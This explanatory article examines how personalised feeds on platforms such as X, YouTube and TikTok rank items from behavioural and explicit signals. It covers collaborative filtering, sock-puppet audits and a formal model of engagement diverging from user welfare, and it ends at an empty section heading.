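# Recommender systems as filters: how much personalised feeds can infer from behaviour and how much users must tell them

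## What a personalised feed is and what it learns from

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger stock. The items may be videos, posts, news articles, songs or products. On social media and video sites, the result is a feed, an ordered stream of items that differs for every user. Facebook's Feed, the YouTube home page and the For You page on X (formerly Twitter) are personalised feeds. A chronological feed lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and involves no prediction.

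Computer scientists class recommender systems as a form of information filtering. Decker (2025), in *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems*, says they predict the rating or preference a user would give an item, with the aim of relieving information overload. Platforms justify ranking similarly. Facebook (2021) argued on its engineering blog that, without ranking, promotional posts and posts from acquaintances who post a lot could bury those from the people a user is closest to.

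A filter can only let through, hold back or reorder items that already exist. It also needs a rule for what makes one item better than another for a particular person, and somebody has to supply that rule. Platforms take most of it from what users do. It is disputed whether that is enough or whether users have to say what they want by choosing sources, pressing buttons or writing instructions.

### How a platform builds a feed

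Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI* that by the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items, too many for any single ranking model to evaluate each time somebody opened the app. Platforms therefore split the work. A fast search first retrieves a candidate pool of the few hundred or thousand items that look promising for this user. A heavier model then evaluates each candidate and ranks the pool.

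The June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes four steps for short videos. The system gathers reels from accounts the user follows, reels similar to those the user recently interacted with, and reels from similar accounts. A lightweight model cuts these to roughly 10 to 100. Further models then predict how long the user would watch each reel and whether they would finish it, like it, skip it, hide it or ask to see less of its kind. Finally, the system scores each reel and sorts the reels by score.

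Meta lists the predictions there but not how much each one counts. X released the weights for its predictions in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X says its For You feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts found by searching everyone else's, and that one model predicts engagement for both. Engagement here means the actions a platform measures and rewards, chiefly watch time, clicks, likes, replies and shares.

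An independent walk through that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer traced it with the help of AI, follows a single request. The system gathers a few thousand posts, scores them, keeps 50 and shows 35. The spare 15 are there because the checks on whether a post may appear at all run after the ranking and remove some. For each candidate the model makes about sixty separate predictions, and a simple formula combines them:

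score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Each P is the predicted chance that this user will take a particular action on this item (or, for a few terms, a predicted quantity such as seconds of viewing). Each w is a fixed weight that sets how much the action counts. Ordering items by such a sum is called engagement-based ranking. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the same ratio of 40 to 1 between a copied link and a like.

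*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chances that one viewer will take each action. The formula doesn't count reports that other people have already made. People have claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, but this misreads the weights. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect on the order of posts. If the model gives a user a 20% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.1 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

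### Two videos and three weights

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Two videos remain in a user's candidate pool: a guide to repairing a bicycle and a clip of two strangers arguing in the street. For each video, the model predicts how likely the user is to watch to the end, press "like" and press "not interested". The platform gives these actions weights of 1, 2 and −2.

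| | Watches to the end | Likes | Presses "not interested" | Score with weights 1, 2, −2 | Score with weights 1, 2, −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Street argument | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

With the first set of weights the repair guide scores 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.48. The argument scores 0.60 + 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.58 and goes to the top. Now the platform changes one number, the weight on "not interested", from −2 to −10. The guide drops to 0.40, the argument falls to 0.18, and the order flips. (The two videos tie when that weight is −4.5.)

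The user did nothing between the first ranking and the second, and the model's predictions did not change. Even with perfect predictions, somebody would still have to decide how many finished videos are worth one annoyed viewer in order to rank the feed. That decision is the filter's criterion, and it cannot be derived from data on what the user will do next.

Platforms often revise the weights in this sum. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread, Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, lists five successive weights for "not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight of a like rose proportionally more over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for a predicted "not interested" fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Only the proportions between the weights affect the order of posts, so a single weight is hard to interpret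 on its own.

Larger revisions change which action counts most. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and session length as its main targets. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations in the literature. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing. The other is that watch time converts more directly into advertising. Both can be true, but they differ on whether the new targets reflected what viewers valued or what YouTube did.

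X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625 and that of the third by 0.4375, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. A further step accepts some lower-scoring posts to add variety. X's staff wrote these adjustments by hand, using their editorial judgement of what a good feed looks like.

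### Behavioural and explicit signals

The system bases its predictions on behavioural and explicit signals. A behavioural signal is something a user does while using the feed, such as watching, clicking or skipping, from which the system infers interest. Researchers also call this implicit feedback. An explicit signal is something a user does to tell the system a preference, such as giving a rating, pressing "not interested", answering a survey or writing a request. According to Decker, explicit signals are clear but scarce, since most people don't bother to rate things, while ordinary use produces many behavioural signals that are noisy and harder to interpret.

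Real feeds learn from both users' behaviour and what users tell them. YouTube lists watch history and search history among its primary signals, alongside subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "not interested" presses, requests not to recommend a channel, and surveys that ask viewers to rate what they watched. Its home page relies primarily on watch history, while the suggestions beside a video rely mainly on the video playing.

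Some actions fall between explicit and implicit feedback. Decker counts a like as explicit, but people on a social network also like a friend's post to be kind, and the platform records the like as engagement either way.

Explicit signals also feed the predictions. On Facebook, pressing "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. For reels, Meta also predicts how likely each user is to ask for less of something. X similarly applies its "not interested" weight to the predicted chance that a user will press the button, rather than to actual presses. So pressing such a button slightly corrects the feed now and also gives the model an example to learn from when predicting future presses.

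The balance between the two kinds of signal shifts over time. When Twitter published an earlier version of its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted with approval that the formula did not seem to use dwell time, the seconds a user lingers on a post. It argued that rewarding dwell time would favour trashy content that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does use dwell time, adding 0.004 to the score for each predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

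### Learning from what people watch

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) described the classic way to turn viewing records into predictions in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They were building a recommender for a digital television service and had no way to collect ratings. They had only a log of which programmes each set-top box had tuned to, and for how long.

They began by distinguishing the numbers in such a log from ratings. Five stars express a stronger liking than three, but repeated use only makes it more likely that the person likes the thing at all. Somebody may watch a series five times and still prefer a film they saw once. Hu and colleagues therefore turned each observation into two quantities.

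Write r for how many times viewer u watched programme i, so that r = 0.7 means 70% of one showing and r = 2 means two full showings. The preference p is binary: 1 if r is above zero, and 0 if the viewer never watched. The confidence c measures how much weight that guess deserves:

c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with viewing, and a value of 40 worked well in the paper's experiments. At that value, a viewer who watched 70% of a programme gets p = 1 with confidence 29, and two full viewings raise the confidence to 81. A programme the viewer never watched gets p = 0 with confidence 1, which is a very weak guess that they do not like it.

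The model then gives every viewer a short list of numbers, the vector x, and every programme a vector y of the same length. It predicts a preference by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written x·y. Nobody tells the model what the entries stand for. It finds the values that minimise this loss:

sum over all viewers and programmes of c(p − x·y)² + λ(sum of ‖x‖² + sum of ‖y‖²)

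The first part is the squared gap between the guessed preference and the prediction, multiplied by the confidence. A mistake about a programme somebody watched twice counts 81 times as much as an equal mistake about one they never watched. The second part penalises large vectors, which keeps the model from fitting noise in the data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the minimum, the method holds the programme vectors fixed and solves for the best viewer vectors, then holds the viewer vectors fixed and solves for the best programme vectors. About ten rounds are usually enough.

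Hu and colleagues trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 boxes and some 17,000 programmes, and tested it on the following week. They removed from each box's test data every programme it had already shown during training, since it is easy to predict that people will watch their usual series. The model ranked all the programmes for each box, and the researchers checked how far down the list they found the ones people went on to watch. A random list would place these at the 50% mark on average. Ranking programmes by overall popularity, with the same list for everybody, put them at 16.46%, and the best version of the new model put them at 8.35%.

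Separating preference from confidence accounted for much of that improvement. With 100 numbers per vector, a model that treated viewing time directly as a degree of liking scored 13.40%, where lower is better. A model that used the binary preference without confidence scored 10.49%, and the full model scored 8.56%.

The television work also had to account for sets left on one channel while their owners cooked or slept, because the log did not show whether anyone was watching. The researchers used their knowledge of how people use televisions to set a rule that gave less weight to programmes following the one somebody had tuned in to. The third show in a row counted for half, and the fifth for about 1%.

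### Borrowing from similar users

The model works for a viewer with a modest history because it also uses other viewers' histories. This is called collaborative filtering, a term coined by the developers of Tapestry, an early system. The oldest form finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and recommends what they liked. A later form treats two programmes as similar if largely the same people watched both, whatever the programmes are about. The alternative, content-based filtering, uses properties of the items, such as genre or author.

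The 2008 model uses vectors to predict one person's preferences from other people's behaviour. Say that Anna and Ben have both watched the same four medical documentaries. To predict those viewings, the model has to give Anna and Ben similar vectors. When Ben watches a fifth documentary, its vector moves closer to his, and so to Anna's. Her predicted preference for it rises, though she has never seen it and the system has no data showing that it is set in a hospital.

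Hu and colleagues could trace such a prediction back to what a household had watched. When their model recommended *Spider-Man* to one household, the five shows that contributed most were *Batman*, *Superman*, *Pinky and the Brain*, *Power Rangers* and *The Legend of Tarzan*. Together they accounted for only 40% of the recommendation, and the rest came from many smaller contributions.

Present-day systems are much larger but use the same principle. YouTube tells users that it compares their viewing habits with similar ones to suggest other things to watch. A feed's inferences about a person therefore depend partly on other people's behaviour. This is a great strength when many people share similar tastes, but it gives the system less evidence to use when someone's interests are unusual.

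### What the log leaves out

Behaviour can be ambiguous even when the record of it is complete. The record also has gaps because of how a feed collects it.

Collaborative filtering cannot find people similar to a new user, who has no history to compare. In the television test, the model did markedly worse for set-top boxes with almost no viewing on record. Beyond that group, extra viewing helped surprisingly little. Hu and colleagues suspected this was because the heaviest users were households in which several people shared one television.

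On 8 August 2023, YouTube announced that people who had switched off their watch history and had no significant earlier history would lose their home-page recommendations, as Android Authority reported. They would see only a search bar and a menu. According to 9to5Google, the company said it made the change because it bases video recommendations on watch history. The rule still applied in 2026. YouTube's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off* extends it to new users who have not yet watched anything and have opted out of recommendations based on history. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* presents the empty page as an option for people who do not want recommendations there.

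YouTube leaves the page blank by choice, though. It filled the page for the same users until that August, and the television test shows that a plain list of popular items does far better than chance. A platform can also use what users have told it. X's code contains an optional mode, off by default, that fills brand-new viewers' feeds almost entirely with posts from accounts they follow until the system has more to learn from.

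Items that a user has never seen are harder to interpret, because they leave no record of behaviour. Somebody who did not watch a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it or may have been out that evening. In the television data, 300,000 boxes and 17,000 programmes make about 5.1 billion pairs, but only some 32 million of them recorded any viewing, so more than 99% of the table was empty. Dropping the empty cells would have left only likes, so Hu and colleagues entered every empty cell as a weak "no". They conceded that a more careful model would distinguish programmes people had rejected from those they had not known about, but they used a single value because it saved a great deal of computation.

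Predictions based on other users' behaviour are less reliable for items few people have seen. The model predicted viewing of popular programmes well but did badly on obscure ones. Content-based filtering helps with new items because it uses properties that are known before anyone has reacted to them. X has added a different, small correction. It can move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed to see how people respond.

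On a modern feed the gap widens, because the system decides what a user can react to. The television log recorded choices from a broadcast schedule that no recommender had arranged. On X, the ranking system picks 35 posts out of a few thousand, the user reacts to those, and the reactions shape the next selection. If the candidate pool holds mostly football, a user who would rather see cooking can only watch football or leave. The log will show some interest in football and none in cooking, and a model trained on it will retrieve more football. To discover the interest in cooking, the platform has to ask the user or show posts that its model ranks low.

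This also makes it harder to tell whether such systems work. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a finding that more than 70% of published studies in the field test models on historical logs, without live users. They warn that such logs naturally differ from live behaviour. A model gets no credit for picking something the user would have loved if the old system never showed it, because the log contains no reaction to it.

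Hu and colleagues noted in 2008 that their test measured how well a model predicts what people will watch anyway, whereas a recommender is meant to lead people to things they would otherwise have missed. They saw no way to measure how well it does this without studying users in depth and asking them.

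## The case that watching behaviour is enough

In 2020 TikTok told its users that the best way to curate their For You feed was to "simply use and enjoy the app". *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of how much say users have over that feed, quotes this advice and lists TikTok's tools for users who want to intervene, which let them refresh the feed, filter out keywords and mark videos as "not interested". People who agree with the advice can still think these tools are useful, but they claim that the feed would work nearly as well if nobody used them.

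In economics, a revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does, while a stated preference is what the person says when asked. Those who favour inference argue that, for picking the next video, revealed preferences are easier to collect and usually more reliable.

### What asking would miss

Behavioural data is plentiful, and users don't have to answer questions to provide it. The television log that Hu and colleagues used in 2008 recorded about a hundred programmes per set-top box in four weeks, and few households would have rated that many. On a short-video app, people get through far more items than that, and most are too short to be worth reviewing.

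People also act on tastes they cannot describe. Somebody may love a certain kind of cooking video but, if asked, say only that they like cooking. They may never have noticed that they prefer videos where the cook doesn't talk, or leaves mistakes in. A collaborative filter can pick up such a taste without naming it, because the entries in its vectors have no labels. It needs only enough other people who finish the same videos. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people struggled to put their needs and motivations into words even when asked. A list of declared interests also leaves out whatever its author forgot or has yet to discover.

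Answering a platform's questions takes effort, and a single answer brings the user little benefit. Rating a twenty-second clip might take five seconds and make no visible difference to the next hundred clips. A platform that relied on answers would learn mainly about the minority of users who enjoy giving them.

Vanity can also make stated preferences unreliable. A viewer filling in a form may tick "science" and "world news" and, in good faith, leave out the celebrity divorces they watch. Viewing is harder to fake because it takes time. A critic will say that the viewer failed to resist the divorce stories and that the form was right. A defender of inference can reply that a platform can't reliably tell weakness from enjoyment, and that it would be presumptuous to overrule how adults spend their evenings because of what they ticked on a form.

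### How platforms came to prefer behaviour

Some of the earliest consumer recommenders worked from behaviour. Gamba and colleagues describe how Amazon recommended products that customers with similar purchase histories had bought, and how YouTube counted clicks. Netflix instead asked its members to rate films from one to five stars. In 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, which are also explicit signals but take less thought to give and carry less detail.

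Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube moved from one behavioural signal, clicks, to another, watch time. Viewers who click on a video because of a misleading title tend to leave early, so watch time could correct for misleading clicks without a survey. Defenders of inference can argue more generally that where one kind of behaviour misleads, the platform should observe more closely.

According to Gamba and colleagues, YouTube's change was part of a wider shift among researchers and engineers towards behavioural signals. Researchers, including Hu and colleagues, had by then described the advantages of these signals over ratings: they are more plentiful, they avoid the ambiguity of rating scales (one person's three stars may be another's four), and they record what people do rather than what they say. In 2016 YouTube's engineers described a two-stage neural network they had trained on what people watched.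 Gamba and colleagues report that researchers still dispute whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards.

### How quickly TikTok finds an interest

TikTok has a reputation for working out what people like within hours. Researchers test this with automated accounts, often called sock puppets. They write a script that imitates a user interested in some topic, let it scroll through the For You feed and count how many videos match the topic.

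Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 automated accounts between June and August 2024. Each account scrolled for about a week and typically saw around 3,000 videos. A language model classified each video, from its description and hashtags, as matching or not matching the account's interest, which was gaming, food or both. If the video matched, the script watched it again, liked it and followed its creator. If not, the script moved on after 5% to 10% of the video's length.

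| Planted interest | Videos seen before the matching share began to rise (average) | Matching share of all videos in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Gaming and food | 93 | 67.2% |

The middle column gives the start of the rise, which the researchers located with a statistical method for finding abrupt changes in a series. Videos on the planted topic came to dominate the feed slightly later. Around the start of the rise, the share of gaming videos grew by an average of 0.9 percentage points with each further video, and the share of food videos by 0.5. At the gaming rate, fifty more videos would add 45 points. Most accounts reached the start of the rise within 200 videos, which Baumann and colleagues equate to about an hour and a half of browsing. The effect was also specific to the planted topic. In several of the gaming accounts, only 2.3% to 3.6%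 of the videos shown were about food.

Those scripts liked videos and followed creators as well as watching, so their results do not show what watching can do alone. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested watching by itself in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. In January and February 2025 they ran new accounts in pairs on TikTok's website, for up to four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. In some pairs, one script's only action was to watch videos for longer when their hashtags matched a list covering films, food, games, pets, comedy and relationships. The share of matching videos in its feed rose steadily. Across the accounts that watched or liked by topic, about 36% of videos matched.

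Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching was the strongest influence on the feed, ahead of following. Earlier audits had ranked following above watching. In 2022, Boeker and Urman found that following had the most influence and that watching had about as much as liking. In 2024, Vombatkere and colleagues combined scripted accounts with viewing histories donated by real users, and estimated that TikTok personalised 30% to 50% of videos. *AutoLike* (2025) summarises their results as showing that likes and follows produced the most personalisation.

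TikTok's system may have changed between these audits, but a simpler explanation is that TikTok did not register most of the likes in the experiment by Mosnar and colleagues. They later used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories matched what the scripts had done almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most of the accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. If TikTok never registered the likes, the experiment is not evidence that watching affects a feed more than liking does, though it still shows that watching alone changes a feed.

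It is hard to say how much this changes the feed. The hashtag list included words as general as "love", "fun" and "cute", and the researchers also counted longer hashtags that contained them. A feed with no personalisation would match such a list fairly often, so the 36% does not measure what TikTok had learnt. The effect was also slight when a script watched everything once and matching videos twice. It became strong when the script watched matching videos four times through, which few people do.

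### Why a planted interest is an easy test

Baumann and colleagues chose gaming and food because both are common on TikTok, so the scripts would meet enough matching videos to signal an interest. Someone interested in Bronze Age metalwork might scroll for days before finding a relevant video to linger on.

Scripted accounts also behave more consistently than real viewers. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers seeded each account with an interest and waited a day for TikTok's system to register it. Over the next 15 days, each account used the For You feed for up to about an hour at a time, skipping anything off-topic after one or two seconds. The quick skip was meant to imitate a person deciding whether a video is of interest, and the researchers noted that it also reinforces the seeded interest. Real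 viewers leave good videos when their bus arrives, watch bad ones because a friend sent them, and may want different things on Monday morning and Saturday night.

Even with such clean signals, the feed did not balance two interests. Baumann and colleagues' dual-interest scripts treated gaming and food alike, but a statistical model the researchers fitted to the resulting feeds estimated that 49% of videos were about gaming and 18% about food. They suggest that gaming might be easier to classify, more plentiful or more engaging to other users. Someone who wanted both equally could hardly have signalled it more consistently than the scripts did, and would still have got nearly three gaming videos for every food video.

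The audits have a deeper limit as tests of inference because scripts have no desires. A script's "interest" in food is the rule that makes it linger on food videos, so its behaviour and its preference are identical by construction. An audit can establish that TikTok detects a pattern of behaviour within a couple of hundred videos, which is impressive, but it can't test whether a person's behaviour matches what they want.

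### Models that read the whole history

The 2008 television model reduced everything a viewer had done with a programme to a single number, the count of viewings. Later systems used many more numbers, which engineers call features. An engineer might guess that it matters how often a user has replied to an author, write code to compute this, and feed the result to the ranking model. The model could use only the features that engineers had thought to compute.

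Newer rankers take the user's history itself as input. They use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which process a sequence and learn which earlier parts matter for a prediction. In a recommender, the transformer uses a list of the user's past actions to predict what they will do with the next post, much as a chatbot's uses the preceding words to predict the next one. Because the list is in order, the model can learn that somebody who liked six posts about last night's match and then scrolled past football this morning has probably seen enough football for now.

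X's For You feed is the best-documented example. X released code for the feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported. Elon Musk, who owns X, said at the time that AI alone had run the feed since November, according to Social Media Today. In the notes to the code, updated on 15 May, X (2026) says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". It adapted the ranking model from Grok-1, a language model built by its sister company xAI.

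Two parts of the system draw on the user's history. The first searches posts by people the user does not follow. One network turns the user's history and profile into a vector, and another turns each post into one. The system compares the vectors as the television model did and retrieves the posts that match best. The second part, the transformer, then takes the history and the candidates and predicts the chance of each action. X blocks the candidates from influencing one another inside the transformer, so a post's predicted chances do not depend on the other posts in the batch.

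Antipov reports that early releases contained mostly a demonstration version of the model. On 13 August, X added the code it uses to train and run the real one. The published design is therefore good evidence of how X ranks posts, but it doesn't show that people are happier with the result, and X reports no test of that in its notes.

The system also uses signals that users give deliberately. The history consists largely of likes, replies and shares, and X's notes also list followed accounts, followed topics and preferences among the inputs. Before ranking, the system removes posts that come from blocked or muted accounts or contain muted words. It also learns from "not interested" presses.

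X's staff also still decide which behaviour should count. In the December 2026 release, Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies. X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with these labels, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was already in force. Replies to such posts are still real behaviour, and a user's history alone does not show that they should count for less.

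Using a transformer to select posts also makes a feed harder to inspect. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist there, called the release less transparent than one might assume. He noted that earlier code had openly shown a preference for Musk's posts, whereas a transformer now controls the selection. Researchers can no longer tell from the code what the feed favours and have to measure it from outside.

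### Can closer observation close the gap?

X is already looking for finer signals. In October 2026 Musk described new models that would predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X had not explained when the models would take effect or how much their predictions would count relative to likes and reposts.

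YouTube's switch to watch time encouraged the hope that a system that tracks behaviour more closely might learn to separate enjoyment from boredom, even if clicks and seconds blur the two. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with two states that most systems record as interest. They define hesitation as the uncertainty and mental effort before a person decides whether something interests them. Tolerance occurs when someone opens a video or product page out of curiosity and carries on after realising that they do not want it.

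The researchers began with two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people. The questions described concrete situations, such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video, rather than using the researchers' own labels. Hesitation was nearly universal. Tolerance repeatedly wasted people's time, frustrated them and reduced their trust in the recommendations. The second survey repeated the measurements with new respondents and added questions about longer-term effects, such as using a platform less or leaving it.

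Zou and colleagues then looked for the same states in activity logs from shopping and short-video platforms. Users who often clicked without buying, or watched only shallowly, later became less active. This fits the surveys, but it does not show that tolerance made them less active, since people already losing interest in an app would also browse it shallowly.

Zou and colleagues ran a stronger test, a field trial on a video platform with millions of users. They compared the existing recommender with versions that treated signs of tolerance separately from signs of interest. The existing recommender counted a half-hearted viewing as a preference of 1, in the television model's terms. The new versions could count it as only weak evidence of liking, or as weak evidence of dislike. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. Zou and colleagues call the gain modest but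 substantial at industrial scale, which is fair because the change mostly relabels data the platform already had.

However, next-day return measures further use, and Zou and colleagues caution that people may return to a system out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. Given the surveys, less frustration is a plausible reason for the gain, but a stronger habit could produce the same retention figure. The researchers also knew which behaviour to relabel because they had asked more than 10,000 people about it. They chose surveys because logs record only observable actions, and tolerance depends on how people feel during them. Inference still has a real advantage, since a platform can recognise half-hearted viewing in millions of users without asking them, but only after it has learnt from other users' answers what such viewing looks like.

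Zhao and colleagues went further and tried to infer why people do things. They argue that systems that only repeat observed behaviour can work against the user. If a student keeps having a chatbot do their homework, such a system will do more of it, even though the student may want to learn the subject and be short of time.

In their method, behaviour latticing, a language model first uses records such as chat logs or screenshots to write plain descriptions of what somebody did. It then groups observations that form a pattern or contradict each other, and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can belong to several groups. The model then uses the proposed motives as new evidence and repeats the process, building layers that cover longer periods. In one of the paper's examples, a person switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons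 a half-written outline. These actions mean little individually, but together they suggest someone who gets more energy from arranging productivity tools than from using them.

The researchers collected 174 ratings of such conclusions and of those from an existing method, on scales from −3 to 3. For depth, meaning how far a conclusion explained behaviour instead of restating it, the lattice averaged 1.17 and the existing method −0.37. For accuracy, the lattice averaged 1.30 and the existing method 1.72. Zhao and colleagues say the gain in depth did not sacrifice accuracy, but the existing method scored higher on accuracy. Some loss would not be surprising, because a claim about why Amy uses a piece of software can be wrong in more ways than a claim that she uses it.

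An AI agent also used the inferred motives to propose actions for 12 people, after at least four days of observing each person's computer use. Across 35 tasks and 140 ratings, the agent addressed people's underlying needs significantly better with the motives than without them, and its immediate usefulness stayed the same. These ratings come closer to measuring satisfaction than return visits do, because they concern whether an action met a need.

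The trial was small, though, and did not test a feed. Zhao and colleagues mention curating social media as a possible use. But their system had screenshots of everything on the participants' computers, while a video platform has data only on what people do inside its own app. A platform could not copy the method from watch histories alone. It would need much more intrusive access, or users would have to run such a system themselves and let it choose for them.

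## The case that behaviour cannot reveal what people want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms make the same mistake as a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes the second bowl too, and goes home wishing they had eaten less.

The host was attentive and well-meaning, and correctly predicted that the guest would eat a second bowl, but was wrong to infer from this that the guest wanted it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore set aside the familiar complaint that platforms chase advertising money, and show that even a platform run solely for its users' welfare can go wrong. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed on the user's behalf would have the same problem if it relied only on the user's engagement.

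Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine, and refusing to serve chips at all would have been an overreaction. The host needs a way to tell which foods people eat more of than they want to.

There is evidence that people's choices conflict in this way. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites a study of the order in which customers of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, rented and returned their discs. What they queued differed from what they got round to watching. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the conflict as between the documentaries people think they should watch and the action films they want at the time.

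### Two selves and one feed

In their formal model, Kleinberg and colleagues split one user into two decision-makers, an impulsive self (system 1) and a reflective self (system 2). They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. These preferences are what somebody wants after considering their goals and how they wish to spend their time. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences should have that status, but the model depends only on the weaker premise that the two selves sometimes want different things.

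The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v, the value: the average benefit the reflective self gets from an item while it is still interested.
- W, the outside option: what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q, the span: the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the moreishness: the chance that an item grabs the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without thinking.

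The impulsive self reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user carries on automatically, whatever the reflective self would have preferred. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

A session therefore has a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of those items brings a net gain of v − W. The overrun lasts as long as items keep grabbing the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gains nothing from those and loses W on each, because they could have been doing something else. Adding the parts together gives:

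expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the user's welfare would be negative, the user stays away, and both welfare and session length are zero. The platform observes session length but not welfare.

Without an impulsive self, p is zero and the overrun disappears. If value stays the same, a longer session then means the user wanted to stay longer and gained more from it. Platforms implicitly assume this case when they treat engagement as a measure of what people want.

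### Nine items for two different reasons

In an invented example, an hour's worth of items gives the user twice as much value as the alternative, so v = 2 and W = 1. The platform starts with one feed and tries three changes.

| Feed | Span q | Moreishness p | Items wanted | Overrun | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Stickier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
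| More absorbing | 0.875 | 0.50 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Stickier still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5 | 5.7 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The stickier feed lengthens the session from six items to nine and cuts the user's welfare from 4 to 1. The more absorbing feed also lengthens the session to nine, but it raises welfare to 7. A platform comparing average session lengths would record the same 50% improvement for both feeds and could launch either one.

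If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, sessions get longer until p reaches five sixths, where the user consumes ten items and gains nothing overall. Slightly beyond that point, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with welfare of exactly zero. They suggest that this resembles a familiar pattern in which the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts. The departure is baffling to the platform because engagement had been rising steadily until then.

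Moreishness is not always bad. Items that appeal to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection, as a well-told history video is. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.80. Welfare then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Session length rises throughout, from 5 items to nearly 14. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only until p reaches 0.5, and session lengths do not show where that point is.

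In the model, the same failure can also happen without an impulsive self, because a feed can hold people longer by taking longer to give them what they came for. Suppose a viewer with perfect self-control wants to fix a tap. Two excellent videos worth 6 each give a welfare of 10. Eight padded videos worth 2 each give a welfare of only 8, but the session is four times as long, so a feed that maximises engagement will still show the padded ones.

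Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities in their model. When the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value. But they also prove that if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising session length comes close to maximising welfare. Their example is calculus tutorials, where the one with the most views might be the best.

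Design matters as well as content. A page of suggested videos gives the reflective self more to choose from, but it also gives the impulsive self more temptations. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one will is 34% with four thumbnails and 72% with twelve. A platform that chose the number of suggestions by testing for engagement would tend to show too many. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which a longer list raises welfare and lowers consumption, because users who fear losing control become more selective about staying.

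### Why watching more closely does not settle it

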